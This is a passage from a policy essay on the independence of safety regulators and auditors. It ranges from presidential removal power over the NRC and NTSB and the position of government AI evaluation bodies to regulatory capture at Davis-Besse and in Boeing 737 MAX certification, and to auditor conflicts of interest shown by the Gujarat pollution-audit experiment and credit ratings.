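There are reasons to think she was right about this board. Besides making recommendations, the NTSB decides pilots' and mariners' appeals, and Roberts counted deciding cases as executive. It can also compel people to testify and hand over documents. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties, and a subpoena to an airline could fit that description. But if every subpoena is executive, hardly any useful investigator could qualify for the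 exception, and the older decision's remark about investigative powers would apply to very little.

The question is open because a district court's ruling does not bind other courts. The Chemical Safety Board would be a clearer test because it doesn't hear appeals. Congress could also try moving an investigative agency out of the executive branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and the Government Accountability Office already works for Congress as its auditor. It is uncertain whether such a body could keep the power to compel evidence from companies.

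The NTSB has become easier to disrupt. When Trump dismissed Brown, experts told Fortune that they could not remember anyone being fired from the board before. After Todd Inman, a Republican, was dismissed in March 2026, the board's website listed only three members, Fortune (2026) reported, although the Senate had just confirmed a fourth. The board had more than 1,000 open cases. It cannot act without a quorum, which prevents a president from leaving one loyal member in charge but also means that enough dismissals could stop the board from approving any report.

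The justices also left open whether the president can dismiss officials appointed by agency heads, and what becomes of ordinary civil servants' job protection. In December 2026, a judge let a dismissed immigration judge challenge the administration's claim that it had constitutional authority for the firing (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Job protection for staff may matter more for safety than protection for commissioners, because inspectors and engineers produce the findings on which commissioners vote.

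### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The White House began to direct the NRC more closely a year before *Slaughter*. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also called for American nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050. Congress had separated the regulator from nuclear promotion in 1974, but the order gave it deadlines designed to serve a growth target.

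In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, and Hanson's second term was due to end in 2029. *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law at the time, so the statutory protection failed in practice before the Court removed its legal basis.

The order also covered the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1956, the AEC had kept the committee's warning about the reactor near Detroit from the public. Trump told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to focus the committee's reviews on new or noteworthy issues. A president can shrink the committee by order but needs Congress to abolish it, because the committee is required by law.

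The resulting programme includes 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the NRC (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Existing rules require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," which means reducing exposure even below the legal limit where they reasonably can. A July 2026 proposal would replace this requirement with fixed thresholds. The NRC would also let some workers' doses be averaged over several years.

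In October the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished a rule that lets companies applying for commercial reactor licences reuse test data and analysis from Department of Energy and Department of Defense projects. The argument for the rule is that repeating a government laboratory's fuel tests takes time and may add nothing. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two reactor companies among the supporters. The Union of Concerned Scientists and agencies from Oregon and New York were sceptical. Opponents pointed out that some of the data could be classified, and that the two departments accept different levels of risk than a civilian regulator does. The Energy Department also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work promoting nuclear power, so the rule brings evidence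 from a promoter of the industry into the regulator's decisions.

The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and that no safety requirement had changed, and it added a subsection to the rule to make that clear. This meets the objection only if the NRC has staff who can find flaws in another agency's data, and it has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks," and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget.

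Ho Nieh, who became NRC chairman in early 2026, rejects the idea that the agency has given up its judgment. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, 2026), arguing that the NRC should not cut itself off from the country's needs. He can point to some results from the first months of 2026, when the NRC approved a fuel facility for advanced reactors and gave TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, a construction permit for a new type of reactor in Wyoming.

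The NRC approved TerraPower's application in about two years, which is fast for a new design. But TerraPower applied before Trump returned to office, and Congress had also been pressing the NRC to speed up, so the order can explain only part of the speed. A quick approval is also weak evidence about safety either way. The reviewers may have dropped unnecessary steps or useful ones, and nobody can tell which from a reactor that hasn't been built yet.

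At the May hearing, senators asked how the NRC would avoid "skipped steps." Murray and Kaptur's letter is more useful because they request information that could settle the matter. They asked which inspections the NRC has postponed to make room for the rewriting, what would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed, and how it will measure whether safety has changed. They also asked for the safeguards committee's letters and for staff members' formal written objections. If those objections are few and minor, Nieh's defence will be much stronger. So far there is no public evidence that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor, but there is good evidence that it now has less protection against being told to license one.

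### Accountability and insulation

Roberts defends presidential control of agencies partly on democratic grounds, because voters then know whom to blame when an agency does badly. He also argues that an agency freed from the president may still face political pressure from members of Congress. The history of the AEC supports this, since much of the pressure to build reactors quickly came from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

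The argument is weaker for safety bodies because elections are a poor check on lax regulation. A weakened inspection programme may not cause an accident for 15 years, by which time the person responsible has left office, and in most cases it never causes one. Elections work better against excessive caution, because companies complain loudly when a regulator holds up safe plants.

Sotomayor instead replied that presidents already had plenty of control. They usually choose the chair, and they influence the budget. The FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next even while its commissioners were protected. On this view, voters could still influence the agency, and protection from dismissal only made it harder to punish a commissioner for a single decision.

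Accountability to voters is a good reason for politicians to decide openly how much risk the public should bear, as Canada's Parliament did in December 2007. It does much less to justify private pressure on the people who estimate the risk, because voters cannot judge pressure they never hear about. In a few EU states, the regulator assesses safety and the government issues the licence. This separates estimating the risk from deciding whether to accept it, as long as the assessment is public.

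American law still allows some of these protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could therefore presumably require the NRC to publish its staff's safety assessment before the commissioners vote. It could also require a supermajority, so that at least one commissioner from the minority party would have to agree. However, a supermajority rule can block good decisions as easily as bad ones, and it offers no protection if the president has already dismissed the minority-party commissioners.

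### Where the government AI bodies stand

Several governments have set up bodies to examine frontier AI models, and all of them have less formal independence than the NRC had before 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test models and publish some of their findings, but neither can license a model or fine a company, so in the terms used here they are government evaluators, not safety regulators. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers, have their models tested, and fine them.

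| Body | Who can instruct it | Who controls its money | Who can remove its head | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress by law; the president by order | Congress, which recovers most of it from licensees | The president, probably without cause since *Slaughter* | Rules, licences, fines |
| CAISI | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the Commerce budget | The Commerce Department | None; works by agreement |
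| UK AI Security Institute | The technology secretary | The department | The department, under civil service rules | None; works by agreement |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, from the EU budget | The Commission, under EU staff rules | Information, testing and fines, through the Commission |

Ministers have already redirected two AI safety institutes without new legislation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned its attention towards crime and national security. Four months later the Commerce Secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a mission that put more weight on American competitiveness. Ministers can use the same power to steer an institute away from awkward questions. A government may still reasonably decide what its own laboratory studies, and the security work may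 be more valuable than the work it replaced.

All three bodies are also part of organisations that promote AI, as Japan's nuclear regulator was part of METI. The conflict does less harm at CAISI and the British institute because they grant no licences, so a minister could at most have them soften or withhold a finding. It is more serious at the AI Office, because the Commission both funds European AI projects and enforces the rules on AI models. EU law requires functional separation for nuclear regulators, and the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, but no similar requirement separates the AI Office from the rest of the Commission.

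On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on voluntary government access to AI models. The order puts the president's authority behind access that had rested on agreements between CAISI and individual companies, but developers can still refuse access and a later president could revoke the order. A proposed bill would make government review of models compulsory.

In October 2026 Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force." An official so close to the president may get other departments to act on a warning that they would ignore from a small institute in the Commerce Department. But Clayton has no protection from dismissal, which makes it hard for him to publish a finding that the president dislikes.

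If Congress wanted a more independent AI body, under *Slaughter* it would have to choose between giving the body regulatory powers and protecting its members from dismissal. A commission that licensed models or fined developers would exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its members. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress would have a better claim to the exception Roberts left open, but it would still have to explain to a court why its work was less executive than the NTSB's. It would also depend on the developers, or on some other agency, for access to the models.

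## How far the regulator depends on the company

A safety commission that no minister can dismiss may still have to ask the company what is happening inside its reactor. Operators and manufacturers hold most of the records and employ most of the specialists, and in some industries they carry out part of the official safety check themselves. This gives them influence over the regulator's decisions. Critics who think that influence is excessive usually call it regulatory capture, often without defining the term precisely.

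### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in 1971, when he argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He was thinking mainly of rules that keep out competitors. He also proposed detecting capture by finding out who gains from a regulation and inferring that its real purpose was to benefit them.

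This method finds capture almost everywhere because every regulation makes somebody better off, as another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out. A rule requiring fireproof aircraft seats enriches the companies that make them, but it may also save passengers.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a narrower definition. On their account, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore:

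1. say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that others could show the claim to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this test will miss some real cases, but think people diagnose capture far too often. The risk of missing cases is considerable in safety regulation, because companies do much of their persuading in private. An outsider without the Japanese parliamentary commission's power to demand documents may never see it.

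They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains overall. Stigler and many of his followers moved quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation, but deregulation makes sense only if the capture is strong.

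Capture is easy to confuse with other reasons for a lenient decision. Suppose an inspector lets a plant keep running with a corroded valve:

- If the plant manager paid her, it is corruption.
- If she measured the valve and had good reason to think it would last until the next shutdown, she honestly agreed with the company, and she would change her mind if the measurements got worse.
- If she did not know what the rust meant, she lacked expertise, and training would help.
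- If the company has worked for years to make inspectors lenient about valves, and they stay lenient when the evidence turns against them, it is capture.

These explanations can overlap. A company might lobby against the budget for the regulator's metallurgists, for instance, and so deliberately keep its inspectors ignorant.

### Information: the hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

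The NRC had two inspectors permanently at the plant, and they had seen many of the signs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office, lists several of them:

- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. It stayed at two to four times the old level after the company repaired a faulty valve.
- The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 28 times in under three years, when previously they had seldom needed cleaning.
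- Acid clogged the filters on the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.
- A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

That inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant at the time. He said he would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. The total leakage also stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak beside the hole was a fortieth of that limit.

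Much of this happened because the NRC sincerely shared the industry's mistaken belief. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a review of the lessons learned, the industry concluded in 1993 that leaking tubes were unlikely to badly corrode a reactor lid because someone would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed. The NRC could have checked this against evidence from France, which took the cracks seriously enough to require extensive inspections at every refuelling and began replacing lids.

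In 2001, staff at a South Carolina nuclear plant found large cracks running around tubes in the reactor lid, which could make a tube snap off and shoot out. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their lids by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March. In September, NRC staff judged that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using, then drafted an order to shut it down.

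The NRC never issued the order. It believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaching the leakage rules, and it could not get that proof until the reactor shut down. The draft order was based on a possible hazard instead. In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could do to change the NRC's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube failed. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials described the measures as "window dressing," and the NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties.

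The NRC's risk estimate also depended on the company. NRC staff put the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious leak at about 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a leak would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a core damage risk of roughly 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC was using its guidance for licence changes, under which it would generally refuse any change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to that risk. The reactor would run for only seven extra weeks, which made the total risk much smaller. But GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion.

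The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside, concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had "in large part" driven the delay. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard, requiring absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve 2003). He replied that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and he thought it unfair to blame the staff for corrosion that nobody knew about. An official in the inspector general's office then told ENR, an engineering magazine, that the office's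 report had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety.

It is hard to say who was right about the money, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the inspector general. Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because some of the company's information was false. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that the company admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running. Prosecutors alleged that engineers claimed to have inspected parts of the lid they could not reach. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor.

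Davis-Besse does not clearly meet the test for capture. FirstEnergy acted deliberately and got much of the delay it wanted, but this was one decision, and all but one of the other owners of highly susceptible reactors agreed to inspect by the deadline. FirstEnergy's lies also count somewhat against capture, because a company that could rely on a friendly regulator would have less need to deceive it. More likely, the NRC knew too little about corrosion and trusted the company's account of its own inspections. These weaknesses could have caused a meltdown just as capture could, but they call for different remedies. The NRC needed specialists who followed foreign experience, and a rule that a company asking for more time must show the original evidence from its past inspections.

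### Staff who come from the industry

Job moves between a regulator and a company are easy to see, but it is hard to prove that they affected a decision. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice-president at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in such cases but not proven. She might have voted the same way without the prospect of a job.

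The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. A company may want to hire an inspector because she is known for finding faults, and one who has approved everything has little expertise to offer. The risk that she will favour a company is greatest when that company could hire her and is waiting for her decision.

The problem is more acute with secondment, because a secondee already knows who his next employer will be. The number of people seconded from the private sector to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has risen considerably since 2012, according to government data that CNIC cited in its 2026 criticism of the authority. CNIC concedes that secondees' share of the staff, which numbered 1,064 in 2025, is not particularly high.

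Keeping secondees in the licensing departments away from their own employer's business deals with the most obvious conflict, but it works less well in an industry with few companies and many shared interests. An engineer on loan from one utility could help assess another utility's flood defences, knowing that a strict decision would soon affect his own employer. The law that created the authority was stricter with officials, generally barring its staff from transferring back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power.

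Borrowing staff can still be justified, because a regulator with nobody who has run a reactor may miss the kind of problem the NRC missed in Ohio. CNIC objects to the arrangement itself but identifies no licensing decision that a secondee distorted. Japan could keep most of the benefit by placing secondees only in research and training, and hiring permanent staff to assess licences.

### Delegation: how Boeing helped to certify the 737 MAX

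An airliner has far too many parts for government engineers to check them all, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. At the time of the 737 MAX, the process went roughly as follows:

1. Boeing proposed a plan that listed the safety rules for each part of the aircraft and how it would show that the part met them.
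2. The FAA decided which items to check itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carried out the tests and analyses.
4. For delegated items, other Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, reviewed the work and decided on the FAA's behalf whether it met the rules.
5. The FAA approved the design, relying on the representatives' decisions for the items it had delegated.

The representatives were supposed to act as the FAA would, but Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly, but under the later system it dealt with its representatives through the company.

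The FAA delegated the approval of new flight control software called MCAS. The software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single external sensor. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, until the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

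The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. According to Business Jet Traveler, a trade magazine, authorized representatives in several cases failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly but did not tell the FAA.

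The committee called the FAA's weak oversight a result of regulatory capture. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," a finding quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). This is the kind of deliberate pressure that Carpenter and Moss require as evidence of capture. But the main examples concerned rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection for fuel tanks on another Boeing aircraft, not MCAS. The FAA's engineers mostly did not know enough about MCAS to object. The evidence therefore supports capture more strongly as an explanation of the FAA's general deference to Boeing than as an explanation of the crashes.

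Congress was partly responsible too. In a law signed 24 days before the first crash, it had told the FAA to make fuller use of delegation. It changed direction in December 2020, with a law that kept delegation but put the FAA back in closer contact with the people doing the work:

- The FAA must approve each new authorized representative and assign its own experts to advise them.
- Representatives may speak directly to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.
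- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

The last requirement is the most closely tied to the accidents, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds. The protection for representatives helps only if they use it, and those who hope for promotion at Boeing may be unwilling to.

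The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval of each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again for both models, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA argued that this would free inspectors to watch production in the factory. The change is less worrying than the delegation of MCAS, because checking that a finished aircraft matches an approved design takes less judgment than deciding whether the design is safe, and because the FAA can compare the aircraft Boeing approves with those its own inspectors approve.

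### Inspectors who work at the plant

A regulator can rely less on what the company tells it by keeping its own inspectors on site. The NRC began doing this in the late 1970s and normally has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Plants must give them the same immediate access as regular employees get, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* describes the plant's two inspectors watching a test of whether safety equipment would start in the right order, and following work on the sump that would collect cooling water after an accident.

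An inspector who spends every day at a plant may come to see it as her own. She eats with its engineers, may live in the same small town, and knows how many jobs a shutdown would threaten. To limit this, the NRC moves resident inspectors after at most seven years at a site. They are not allowed to own shares in the companies they regulate, and are expected to avoid close friendships with plant staff. But after each rotation, the new inspector needs many months to learn a large plant and may at first rely more on the company to explain things.

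These rules would not have prevented the failure at Davis-Besse, because nothing suggests that the resident inspectors were too close to FirstEnergy. They saw the rust and acid but did not know what these meant, and they passed on too little to people who might have known. The company wrote several hundred problem reports each month, far more than two inspectors could follow up, and the regional office was short of staff. Access is therefore useful mainly when an inspector's observations reach specialists, and the same is true for evaluators embedded in AI companies.

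The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) draws on nearly 50 interviews with experienced staff and leaders at regulators and operators in 13 countries. They generally thought that respectful cooperation made both sides more careful about safety. An operator who fears a slow and hostile review may not propose an improvement, and one who waits for instructions may stop looking for problems. The interviews are weak evidence about accidents because they record the beliefs of insiders, who have reason to prefer pleasant relations. The agency also says that cooperation suits well-run operators and that regulators should be more prescriptive with others, but at Davis-Besse the NRC could not tell which kind of operator it had.

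### The inspector who used to work there

Suppose a regulator hires an engineer who maintained a plant's cooling system for 12 years, and considers making her its resident inspector there. She knows which valves stick and which managers hide bad news. She may also own shares in the company, have friends in the control room, and take some pride in the system she looked after.

When a regulator hires someone from the company, her financial ties are the easiest to deal with. The regulator can require her to sell her shares and bar her from returning to the company for several years. US federal ethics rules generally keep a new official off specific matters involving a recent employer for a year. She should not judge her own past work for longer than that, because she would be slow to find fault with it even if she is honest. She can brief the inspector who reviews it and suggest where to look.

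Her habits of thought are harder to change. FirstEnergy's staff came to treat washing acid off the coolers as routine maintenance. Someone who had done it for years might know more about the coolers than anyone at the NRC, but be the least likely to ask why they needed so much cleaning.

The best solution is probably to send her to a different company's plant with a similar reactor. She would lose some knowledge of the site and nearly all her loyalties, but keep most of her technical knowledge. She would also notice when practices at the new plant differed from those at the old one. By the autumn of 2001, all six other reactors built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, so an engineer from any of those plants would have had good reason to ask to see the lid.

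## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay the firms that check their accounts, pollution or factory conditions, and some AI developers pay the organisations that test their models. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because an auditor who finds fault may lose the client. A government inspector earns the same salary whether or not she finds fault with a plant.

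### When honesty pays

A simple inequality can illustrate the conflict. An auditor who has discovered a problem gains by reporting it when

d × L > r × V

where d is the chance that someone catches a false report, L is what the auditor loses if that happens, r is the chance that an adverse report costs her the client, and V is what that client is worth to her.

Suppose the auditor finds that a chemical plant emits more than the law allows. Keeping the plant as a client would bring her $20,000 in future profit, and there is a 60% chance it will drop her if she reports the breach. Reporting it therefore costs her $12,000 on average. If she hides the breach, she has a 2% chance of losing her licence, which is worth $200,000 to her, so hiding it costs her $4,000 on average. She is therefore $8,000 better off, on average, if she hides it. The table shows what happens if a government changes one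 thing at a time.

| Reform | Term it changes | d × L | r × V | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $4,000 | $12,000 | Lying |
| The regulator assigns the auditor | r falls to zero | $4,000 | $0 | Honesty |
| A second team re-checks a fifth of audits | d rises to 20% | $40,000 | $12,000 | Honesty |
| The penalty more than doubles | L rises to $500,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | Lying |
| The auditor may not sell the client other services | V falls to $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,800 | Lying |
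| The client must change auditors next year | V falls to $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Honesty |

The numbers are invented, and different ones would change some of the answers. But a heavier penalty will generally do little while the chance of detection is so low. The table omits paying the auditor from a public fund because that alone changes none of the four terms. If the plant still picks its auditor, it can drop her, and she then loses the fund's fee instead of the plant's.

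The inequality also assumes that the auditor has taken the measurements and knows the true results. If her fee does not cover the cost of measuring, she has another reason to make the results up.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report.

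Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, followed new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before. Under the new rules:

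1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

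Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system to check whether auditors there had reported honestly. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and most of their readings were just below the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

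The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. This difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

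Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants were the most likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

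The experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed, because each plant got either the whole package or none of it. There were too few plants to test the rules separately, and Duflo and colleagues thought some rules would not work on their own. They argue, for instance, that auditors would accept higher pay without doing better audits if nobody checked their work.

Two comparisons suggest that accuracy-based pay and re-checks may each have made auditors more accurate. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the same time may explain the results.

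Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, based on strong assumptions. The regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong.

### Judgements that are harder to check

A second team can measure a chimney's emissions a week later and expect a broadly similar number, but many audits can't be checked this way. For example, a forest protection project may sell carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions it claims to have prevented. The auditor has to judge how many trees someone would have felled without the project. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports that Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection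 Agency, counted over 100 judgements in a single carbon audit.

Giles and Cary Coglianese examined 95 carbon projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. All were registered with Verra, the largest carbon credit registry. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of them. Verra replied, in *Beyond the Headlines*, that the researchers had picked these projects, out of 2,485 on its register, because they overstated credits. This is a good reason not to treat 64% as a failure rate, but the figure still suggests that the problem was not confined to a few bad auditors.

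Random assignment should carry over fairly well to complex audits, because it stops the client from threatening to switch auditors, whatever the audit measures. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses carry over less well, because two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, and a bonus for agreeing with the second expert could reward conventional answers. A regulator could still re-check the parts that have definite answers, such as whether the auditor read the records she cites and whether repeating her tests gives the same results.

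According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), Giles and Coglianese also blame unconscious bias in favour of the client. Penalties do little to reduce this bias, because they cannot deter an auditor from a mistake she doesn't know she is making. Having someone other than the client choose the auditor may help more, since she then has less reason to want a particular answer.

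### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to default. American agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging issuers too. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

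Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers began to predict defaults more accurately and promptly than those paid by investors. One explanation is that companies shared more private information with agencies they were paying, so S&P may have raised some ratings because it knew more. This doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, but it suggests that bias may not account for the whole increase.

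Rating agencies did much worse before 2008, when they gave top ratings to many securities made from home loans that borrowers then failed to repay. A few large banks brought the agencies much of this business and could take it to a rival, so both r and V were high. Moody's employees later testified that the company had pushed them to focus on revenue and market share. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

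The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for ratings, noting that even among mortgage securities, higher-rated ones defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly. An agency could rate every security far too generously and still get the ranking right, and investors who relied on a top rating to mean "very safe" would lose money. The conflict of interest was not the only cause of the agencies' errors, since many people with no fee at stake also misjudged house prices.

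Charging investors creates a different bias, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters favour their client's position, though less so when sophisticated investors are likely to scrutinise the rating. It is also hard to charge readers for a rating that everyone can copy, or for any audit with public results, because few people will pay for a report they can read for free.

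### Company audits before and after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit, which made Enron a very valuable client. At the time, the accounting profession largely supervised itself, and big firms reviewed one another's work.

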